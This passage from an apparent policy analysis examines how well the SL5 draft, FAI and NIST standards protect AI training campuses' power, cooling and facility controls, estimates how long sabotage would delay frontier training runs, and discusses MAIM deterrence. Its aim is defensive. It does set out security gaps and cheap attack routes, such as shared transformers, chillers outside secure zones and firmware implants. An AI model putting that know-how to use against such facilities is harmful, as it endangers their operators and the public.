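Thiergart and colleagues do include availability in their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. They note that states have strong incentives to acquire the most advanced AI or "prevent rivals from doing so", so states have a motive for sabotage as well as theft.

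However, the draft's objectives apply to a list of critical assets: the most sensitive models, AI research and software, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models. The list leaves out the computers and the power and cooling that keep them running. Under a literal reading, a company could meet the availability objective by keeping a safe copy of a model, even if it had no working cluster to train it on. Thiergart and colleagues probably didn't intend that, but they were evidently thinking mainly about information. The Task Force had working groups for machine, network, software, supply chain and personnel security, but none for buildings or OT.

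A lab concerned with sabotage and other threats as well as the theft of weights and encryption keys has to follow more of ICD 705's rules for secure rooms than a lab concerned only with theft. Even the broader set of rules may do little to protect the cooling system, since ICD 705 is mainly about secrecy. Thiergart and colleagues accept that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centers. Those extra rules would be a natural place to cover facility equipment.

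The draft's own building requirements also focus on secrecy. The draft requires that openings for ventilation, power and fire suppression leave no gap in the secure perimeter. It also requires dedicated power conditioning so that outsiders can't learn about the computing by analyzing the power line, but neither requirement keeps the electricity on.

Thiergart and colleagues return to power, cooling and fire suppression in their closing list of open questions, where they ask how to isolate this infrastructure when several secure areas share it. The one-line entry gives no reason, so they could be worried about signals passing between areas, one failure stopping work in every area, or both.

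### Which equipment falls inside the secure area?

The draft divides sites into Red Zones, where staff may process or store protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. These definitions put part of the cooling system in Red Zones and part in Black Zones.

A CDU in the data hall would be in a Red Zone, where a technician from the manufacturer would need a constant escort with the highest clearance and staff would have to log everything the technician did. The outdoor chiller that supplies the CDU would probably be in a Black Zone, where those rules don't apply, even though an attacker could stop the servers through either machine.

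A well-isolated facility network therefore gets less protection from the standard, because its controllers have no path to the weights. But the draft requires any system with network access to protected information to be inside a Red Zone, and NVIDIA allows the BMS to connect to the cluster's management software for leak reports. If that connection counts as access, the BMS would have to move into the Red Zone, perhaps along with every controller on its network.

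That would be impractical for cooling towers and outdoor transformers. The owner could use hardwired signals instead, or try to satisfy the standard with a one-way gateway. A future version of the standard should specify whether such a gateway is enough.

### Supply chain and network rules

Three of the draft's nine supply chain controls give guidance specific to AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing. For example, the lab has to test a sample before accepting a delivery, and the chips need protection against tampering.

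The other six tell the lab to apply NIST's general guidance to its suppliers and critical components. They call for:

- several suppliers where possible, to avoid single points of failure
- the same security terms for subcontractors as for the main contractor
- continuous assessment of suppliers
- measures to keep out counterfeit parts
- inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests
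- an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how critical their products are

The draft's supply chain protections can cover facility equipment. A lab that classified its UPSs as critical hardware would have to inspect them. But the draft leaves that classification to the lab, and a security team that works mostly on chips could easily overlook a pump controller.

The draft's firmware rules are also stricter for accelerators than for facility equipment. Accelerators must reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if an attacker controls the server. The draft has no comparable rule for protective relays or battery inverters.

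The network controls mainly protect the boundary around the training network and the weights. They forbid external connections to that network, but the ban would not cover a manufacturer's monitoring line into a separate facility network. The ban on wireless devices, however, clearly does apply to facility equipment. It covers everything in a Red Zone, including a coolant distribution unit or a rack battery, and staff must physically remove or disable any wireless capability.

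Another rule requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every network link between sites. Unlike a spare UPS, a second encryptor makes an outage more likely. Suppose each one is out of action 1 percent of the time, independently of the other:

two encryptors in a row: 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 2 percent of the time without a link

A saboteur can cut the link by stopping either encryptor, even though a spy would have to defeat both to read the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues recognize the problem and list backup arrangements for the encryptors among their open questions.

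### How rules against theft can make an outage worse

The draft requires each group of systems that handles the weights to stay in a single facility, and any transfer that exceeds the limit on outgoing data to leave on encrypted drives.

If the limit is low enough that stealing the weights would take a year, the owner would also need a year to send them to another campus over the same link. After a serious cooling failure, staff would have to physically carry the model to another site, which would need enough free computers and the same level of security. The company could prepare by regularly taking encrypted checkpoints to a second site. Without that preparation, the limit makes each campus more dependent on its own cooling equipment.

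Strict access rules can also delay repairs. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is in a Red Zone, so a technician who arrives at night to fix a CDU can't start until enough authorized people are there. In notes reprinted in the draft, NIST warns about requiring two people to approve an action when safety depends on an immediate response. The owner could reduce these delays by having enough cleared staff on every shift and training some of them to repair pumps.

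The draft allows accelerators to erase sensitive data in response to tampering. If overheating or a voltage disturbance could also trigger this, a facility fault might erase encryption keys as well as stop the servers. The lab should ask the chip manufacturer what triggers the erasure and confirm the answer by testing before a long training run.

A lab therefore can't properly assess the rules against theft without someone who knows the power and cooling systems, but that isn't a reason to drop the rules.

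### Will a later version cover more?

The March draft is deliberately incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues plan to base the full SL5 standard on the Pentagon's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information, which include other government security rules. All of these are based on NIST's catalog, which has controls for emergency power, fire protection and temperature, so the full standard may well include those controls. They would help, but they deal mostly with whether backup equipment exists and works, and less with whether someone has altered its firmware.

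There is little sign of change so far. An online copy of the standard from Thiergart and colleagues, marked as updated on June 4, 2026, has 43 controls in ten families, the same numbers as in March. On its page on *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, the choice of physical rules still depends on whether sabotage is a concern. An *SL5 Control Catalog* also starts from the Pentagon's cloud requirements and adds optional sets of controls, but it has no named author, so it is weak evidence of what the Task Force will adopt.

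### The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines how well widely used standards from NIST and other bodies suit a single-owner data center that trains frontier models, which closely matches the isolated campus. Its main finding is that these standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls are still useful.

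The executive summary lists six groups of gaps. The last, on physical security and leaking signals, notes that OT becomes more important to protect when the attacker is a capable state, but none of the summary's near-term recommendations concerns OT. The summary advises owners to start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems, protect checkpoints, and secure the network that staff use to manage the servers.

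Protecting checkpoints would also help a lab recover from a power or cooling failure. But the foundation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Keeping more copies in more places makes both recovery and theft easier. A lab that considers only theft will probably keep too few copies.

The foundation also recommends response plans for incidents specific to AI, such as stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints, and sabotage of training data. Sabotage here means corrupting what a model learns. The SL5 draft often uses the word similarly, for attacks that spoil research. A manager who reads that a plan covers sabotage could therefore wrongly assume that it covers the chillers. Owners who follow the foundation's advice could easily add two more incidents, a sudden loss of cooling and a relay that staff no longer trust.

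### NIST's separate project for OT

NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is the clearest about what it leaves out. It covers only the computing environment, meaning the systems that run AI workloads, store their data and control access to them. Guo and Tomlinson write that fully securing a data center also means considering the site perimeter, the building, the OT that manages power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, and that a "correlative initiative" will cover these.

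They mention OT again in a passage on denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users. They note that an attack on power or cooling can have this effect, but leave the details to "a separate ongoing effort", for which they give no title or date.

NIST has therefore postponed the subject, not overlooked it. Still, readers could misunderstand the draft because, after the introduction, Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment. Anyone who quotes a later page without that explanation may think the recommendations cover the whole site.

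Other NIST activities also include OT. *Securing AI Data Center*, NIST's announcement of a workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026, lists OT, facility construction, power and the supply chain among the topics. NCCoE, NIST's center for applied cybersecurity, has announced a project on finding and tracking OT equipment, though not specifically for AI. NIST's general guide to OT security already applies to the relays and PLCs on an AI campus, so owners don't need to wait for the workshop or the project.

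Splitting the subject between two documents lets specialists in each field work on what they know. The main risk is that each team will expect the other to deal with anything that is partly computing and partly OT, such as the connection that carries leak alarms between the BMS and the cluster's software.

The order in which the documents appear also matters, because if the OT document comes out much later, owners will have detailed advice on the computing side well before they have any on some of the fastest-moving attacks. Song and colleagues report that attacks on data center management software mainly degrade service or cause malfunctions, while attacks on the grid or on power converters spread faster across racks and may make the whole power system unstable.

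### What AI companies have disclosed

Security staff from several AI companies contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security; Dane Stuckey, who leads information security at OpenAI; Jason Kichen of the cloud company Fluidstack; and former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. The draft says that the people it acknowledges do not necessarily endorse everything in it. The acknowledgments are also not evidence of how any of these companies protects its chillers.

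It does suggest that attitudes have changed somewhat. Less than a year earlier, a report by Harris and Harris quoted a former cyber operative as saying that "no one is even thinking about" replacing the Chinese-made components in AI clusters with ones secure enough for SL5. At least some senior security staff have now helped with a draft that calls for inspections and supplier checks.

Harris and Harris report that data center builders and operators usually take their security requirements from contracts with the companies that use the site, rather than from shared best practices. A lab could have strict rules for its pumps without making them public, so a lack of published rules doesn't prove neglect.

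Companies could say more without revealing a particular weakness to attackers. They could state whether their contracts cover the firmware of facility equipment, whether technicians may connect their own laptops, and how often staff practice running the plant by hand. Customers and regulators could ask for evidence.

### Is it reasonable to start with theft?

A security team with limited time may sensibly deal with theft before sabotage. Once a state has copied a model, the owner can't make it secret again, and the thief can make as many copies as it likes. After sabotage, the owner can restart a pump and eventually replace even a burned-out transformer. This argument is weaker if the company is racing a rival, because it can't recover the time it loses to repairs.

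Owners also have a stronger commercial reason to prevent outages than to prevent theft. An idle cluster costs its owner money every hour, while much of the harm from a stolen model may fall on other people. A standard can therefore add more by addressing theft. But commercial pressure leads owners to prepare for ordinary failures, with measures such as spare pumps and backup batteries, and gives them much less reason to prepare for a flaw planted in every unit.

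Thiergart and colleagues give a different reason for their choice of subjects. They started with measures that take years, such as building facilities and buying hardware, because a lab can't add them at short notice. That principle is sound, but it is a reason to include facility equipment, since a company that orders chillers and switchgear in 2026 will almost certainly still be using them in 2029. Harris and Harris conclude from their interviews that existing data centers probably can't be upgraded to SL5.

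The next SL5 draft could therefore include a short set of purchasing requirements for facility equipment. The owner would need a parts list and a copy of the firmware for each controller, equipment that works without an internet connection, and independent mechanical protection for the most expensive machines. Practice in manual operation and rules on technicians' laptops are just as important, but they can wait for a later version because a lab could introduce them in weeks or months.

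| Document | Main subject | Coverage of power, cooling and building controls |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Theft of model weights | Outside its stated aim |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Models, research and data | General supply chain rules could apply; wireless ban and escorts inside Red Zones; shared infrastructure left open |
| Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026 | Gaps in existing standards for AI training | OT named as a gap; no near-term recommendation in the summary |
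| Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026 | The computing environment | Left to a separate NIST project |

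## How long would facility sabotage delay a frontier training run?

An attack on power or cooling costs a training run the work done since its last checkpoint, the time needed for repairs, and the time staff spend testing the equipment before they restart:

delay = lost work + repair time + retesting time

Checkpoints limit how much training a power failure erases, but not how long repairs take. If a company saves a checkpoint every hour, a failure erases at most an hour of training, and half an hour on average. After serious damage, nearly all the delay comes from repairs and tests.

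More work can be lost if a fault corrupts the training before anyone notices. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company ByteDance that detects hidden failures by a fivefold jump in the metrics engineers use to track training. By then the errors have affected the model, and staff may have to return to a checkpoint saved before the fault.

### How large runs survive failures

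Large training runs break down constantly without any sabotage. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or roughly one every three hours, and most came from faulty hardware. Useful training still took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time, so the interruptions cost at most 5.4 days between them:

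5.4 days ÷ 466 interruptions ≈ 17 minutes each

Meta kept the losses down by shortening start-up and checkpointing and by building tools that quickly found the cause of a failure. Earlier developers had more trouble with failures. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions a run that lost 56 percent of its time to them. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), developers usually had to restart interrupted jobs by hand. One team began saving checkpoints more often and lost much less work on its next large model.

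Newer systems recover better still. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance kept a run on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work 97 percent of the time for three months. It also counts 38,236 obvious failures in that period, or one every three and a half minutes. If all of them had hit this run, each would have wasted only about six seconds, so the count probably includes other jobs.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's averages of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3's training run. Operators of large clusters are therefore well practiced at restarting training runs.

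Training teams' experience with recovery comes mostly from losing a few servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a small run on 60 servers, with four more in reserve. When a server failed, staff swapped in a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint. A cooling failure can stop the working servers and the spares together, so these records are good evidence about checkpoints but weak evidence about how long a building takes to recover.

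### Three cases for a 90-day run

Suppose a company plans to train a model for 90 days on one campus, and an attacker cuts the power for 12 hours. With hourly checkpoints, the company loses at most 13 hours, or 0.6 percent of the run. If staff then spend two days testing the switchgear and servers, the delay rises to 61 hours, or just under 3 percent. Repeating the 12-hour outage every week would add about a week in total, but each outage would give investigators another chance to find the cause.

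In the second case, the attacker disables 30 percent of the computing capacity with 60 days of training left. If training speed falls in proportion, the remaining work takes:

60 days ÷ 0.7 ≈ 86 days

If the lost capacity stays offline, the run finishes about 26 days late. If staff restore it after 30 days, the delay is 9 days, because the run loses 30 percent of each day until then. In practice, speed may fall by more than 30 percent, because engineers have to divide the model among fewer GPUs and some healthy servers may be unusable without the ones that failed.

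In the third case, sabotage shuts down the company's only suitable site for six months. The run finishes six months late, about nine months after it started, even if every checkpoint survives.

| Event during a 90-day run | Added time |
|---|---|
| 12-hour outage, hourly checkpoints | Up to 13 hours |
| The same outage, then two days of tests | Up to 61 hours |
| 30% of capacity lost for 30 days | 9 days |
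| 30% of capacity lost with 60 days left, no repair | 26 days |
| Only site lost for six months | Six months |

Slow degradation causes a smaller delay than an attacker might hope. Meta noticed that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds. A constant 2 percent slowdown would add less than two days to a 90-day run. To add ten days, an attacker would have to slow the whole run by 10 percent, which engineers who noticed a 1 percent change would probably detect.

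### How long have real repairs taken?

CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest derivatives markets, halted trading for more than ten hours on November 28, 2025, when the cooling failed at a data center near Chicago. The site never lost power. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. CyrusOne, which operates the site, brought in more staff and extra cooling equipment.

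According to a confidential report cited in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), the first technical problems appeared about 12 hours before the outage stopped trading. CME had a backup site in the New York area but chose not to use it. A person quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) said the information CME had at the time pointed to a brief outage. A saboteur who could make a cooling failure look minor might similarly lead an AI company not to switch to a backup site.

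A fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon caused a much longer interruption. It began on September 26, 2025, while contractors were moving aging lithium-ion batteries off the server floor as a precaution, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). The government needed 95 days to restore all 709 affected systems, as Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports. It never recovered the contents of G-Drive, which stored officials' files and had no backup.

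Most of the Daejeon center's systems were restored sooner. Asia Business Daily's *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed* reports that 696 of them were running there again by the 50th day. The other 13 went to a center in Daegu. An AI company should be able to restore its software faster, because it would have one large job to restart instead of hundreds of separate services. But it would need most of the site's power and cooling to train at close to full speed, whereas a government can restore its most important services on a few servers.

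The longest outages followed Iranian drone strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in March 2026. Drones directly hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and that firefighting caused water damage (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

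At the end of April, Amazon expected the UAE repairs to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). By late October, more than seven months after the strikes, it had not restored service in Bahrain and parts of the UAE (EnterpriseAM, *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026). AWS told customers that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones.

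These sites show that physical damage can close a data center for more than half a year, but they are a poor guide to how long a technical repair takes, because the danger of further attacks may have slowed the work or made Amazon reluctant to rebuild. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site as well. Sabotage through a pump controller would leave the building intact, and staff could start repairs the same day.

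### Waiting for replacement equipment

Owners of damaged equipment may wait far longer for a replacement to arrive than it takes to install. Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that many critical data center components were on multi-year back order, but they did not give separate figures for transformers, switchgear, chillers and turbines, and the waits for these may differ greatly. A supplier's quoted delivery date for each expensive machine would give a much better estimate of the possible delay than an industry average.

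A crisis may also lengthen or shorten these waits. Harris and Harris expect China to divert generators and transformers to its own AI projects without announcing it, so American buyers would see only longer delays. But they think special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for key components. The government might, for example, move a damaged AI campus ahead of other customers in a factory's queue.

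A long wait for one machine doesn't always mean a long delay. Suppose ten equal transformers supply a campus, there is no spare, and one fails at the start of a 90-day run. With 90 percent of its power, the campus finishes in:

90 days ÷ 0.9 = 100 days

Losing one of the campus's ten transformers delays the run by ten days, even if the replacement takes two years to arrive. Until it arrives, every later run on the campus also has a tenth less capacity. If all ten transformers fail, the run stops. Shared equipment whose failure could stop the whole campus therefore deserves the most protection.

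A company that is building several campuses can also take a compatible transformer intended for an unfinished building and install it at the damaged one. The training run then resumes sooner, but the unfinished building opens late.

### Gladstone's six months to a year

An attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion AI data center for six months to a year, according to Harris and Harris's work with former special forces operators.

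A special forces operator said that a strike capable of destroying a key component could cost less than $20,000 if the attacker had the necessary parts. The data center's security lead was then asked how long it would take to get the site running again, and answered, "A year? Six months at least." The next part of the answer is redacted, so readers can't tell whether it gave reasons for such a long repair.

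A security lead should know the site well, but an answer in conversation is much weaker evidence than a repair plan with delivery dates. The cost figure also apparently covers only equipment, leaving out years of training, any surveillance of the site and the risk of retaliation.

Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* repeats the estimate in TIME. The article adds that the brothers learned of a real attack on one component of a similar data center, which would have closed the site for months if it had succeeded. The brothers are again Perrigo's source, and the article doesn't name the site or the component.

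The estimate is for a physical strike, but a cyberattack that destroyed the same component would cause about the same delay, because repair time depends mostly on what broke. Harris and Harris do not show, however, that an attacker could destroy it through a controller. They also write that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, so the $20,000 figure no longer applies at a site that has installed them.

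Six months is still a believable repair time. Replacing a destroyed part could take that long if there were no spare and the factory had a long queue, and the AWS sites have been out of service for longer. But a six-month outage at that site may not mean a six-month delay to a frontier training run, because the largest campuses are much bigger. Stargate Abilene's $32 billion would pay for sixteen such facilities. Disabling one-sixteenth of the computing on a campus like that would add about six days to a 90-day run. To stop the run for six months, an attacker would have to break something the whole campus shares or attack many buildings.

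### Spares, second sites and rented computers

Spare parts are the cheapest way to shorten a repair, as long as they don't share the flaw that disabled the originals. A spare pump can cut a repair from weeks to a day. A spare transformer costs far more, but it may be worth buying if one failure could stop an entire campus.

A second site protects against losses that spare parts can't cover. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes a fully fault-tolerant design as one that duplicates the whole system, including the AI hardware. Duplicating Abilene would cost roughly another $32 billion. A company is more likely to run other work at its second site and interrupt it in an emergency, which would lose revenue but avoid leaving billions of dollars of chips idle.

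A second site is much more useful if staff have rehearsed moving the run there. It should also be far enough away that one attack can't disable both. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep running if one fails. But according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, the damage in Bahrain affected more than one zone and exceeded what the design could withstand. Most customers there had already moved their work to other regions.

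Renting computers from a cloud company could replace part of the lost capacity. American Security Project finds that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so an AI company might not find tens of thousands of GPUs at short notice, especially if the same attack had hit its competitors. It also reports that about 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, mainly because of power constraints. If a campus isolates its training network, moving the model to a commercial cloud would also give up the protection against theft that isolation provides.

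Sabotage may set the company's whole program back by less time than the campus is closed. Researchers can keep running small experiments on other computers during the closure, and they may find a more efficient way to train the model. If the improvement cuts the remaining computing by a third, a run with 60 days left needs only 40 when it restarts, which recovers 20 days of the delay.

### When nobody knows which equipment to trust

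Sabotage can take longer to recover from than an accident with the same damage, because staff have to ask what else the attacker altered. Suppose they find malicious firmware in one rack power supply and have 400 of the same model. If each check takes two hours and ten technicians work in parallel, checking them all takes:

400 × 2 hours ÷ 10 = 80 hours

That is more than three days of round-the-clock work, and it assumes the technicians know what to look for. If they don't trust their own tests, they may want to replace every unit, which could take months if the factory has few in stock or if the owner no longer trusts the manufacturer. Investigators may also want to keep the failed equipment untouched as evidence while operators want to repair it.

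Owners can restart a data center before they fully understand why it failed. In 2025 a UPS failed at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and all the data center's chillers and water pumps shut down. Staff traced the failure to a blown inverter, connected the equipment directly to the utility, and restarted the cooling and then the computers. According to slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), staff did not yet know why the inverter had blown or why the UPS had not switched to the generators.

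Brookhaven had no reason to suspect sabotage, so restarting was sensible even though a brief dip in the utility's supply could then have shut down its computers. An AI company that suspected an attack would face a harder decision, because the attacker might strike again if it restarted at once, perhaps with more damage, but waiting for a full explanation could lose it more time than the original fault did. A reasonable compromise would be to restart part of the campus, save checkpoints often, and keep copies of the suspect firmware for investigators.

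An attacker may be able to cause some of this delay without touching any equipment. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs or claim to have done so, and that the doubt alone might stop the United States from using its models for sensitive work. A claim to have sabotaged pumps or batteries could have a similar effect, though owners with good records from earlier inspections could check it much faster than owners without them.

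### Could the threat of delay deter a rival?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could stop states from racing to build superintelligence. A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to threaten its survival would have a strong motive to disable the project first, and would try covert sabotage and cyberattacks before missile strikes. If every state expected this response, none would gain by racing. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

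*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a stable standoff would require each side to see enough of the other's projects, and be capable enough of sabotaging them. It gives the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program as a precedent, although analysts still dispute how long those attacks delayed the program.

The argument works only if sabotage causes a substantial delay. A state would hardly abandon superintelligence to avoid a 13-hour outage. Delaney sets the threshold at six months and multiplies three rough probabilities: 70 percent that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60 percent that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 percent that the United States would back down:

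0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

These are one analyst's judgments, and the possible attacks include missiles and nuclear weapons, so the chance that sabotaging power and cooling alone would be enough must be lower. By the arithmetic for a 90-day run, saboteurs would have to close every site the company could use or destroy shared equipment that takes many months to replace.

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* gives the most detailed estimate of what a larger attack could achieve, modeling physical strikes on AI chips and the factories that make them. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing AI computing has little effect, because companies install more chips each year than the year before. Attacking the chip factories as well lengthens the delay. In the model, the likely delay is one to five years, and no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

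The defender can recover much of that time. A government that gives 90 percent of the surviving chips to the leading company nearly cancels the effect of a one-time attack on data centers and factories. The results depend on uncertain forecasts of chip production and of how fast AI speeds up its own development, but an attacker still has to prevent replacement as well as destroy what exists. Facility sabotage is weaker in this respect because it usually leaves the chips intact, so the owner can use them again once power and cooling return.

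Sabotage also leaves a rival's knowledge intact. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses a related scheme in which each side could destroy the other's computing capacity. It argues that the United States could copy its model weights and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centers.

Other critics doubt that states would carry out the threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* objects that states have no clear line that a rival's AI project must not cross and could not monitor one reliably, and it questions whether the threats are credible. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* is also skeptical. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development and prepare attacks on its data centers, respectively.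 Their argument is persuasive about preparation, but it is harder to predict whether a government would order the attack and risk a war.

Implants in facility equipment are particularly hard to use as a deterrent because they depend on secrecy. An implant can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but if the attacker reveals it, the rival will search for it and remove it. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* makes a similar point about cyberattacks, which tend to work only once because the victim fixes the flaw afterward. A state could announce that it has such implants without saying where, but the rival might not believe it.

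If MAIM did work, better protection for power and cooling could weaken it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore lists avoiding SL5 security among the policies that someone who favors MAIM might support. That would be risky, because a campus left open to sabotage by a rival state is also easier for criminals and terrorists to attack, and they have no interest in keeping deterrence stable.
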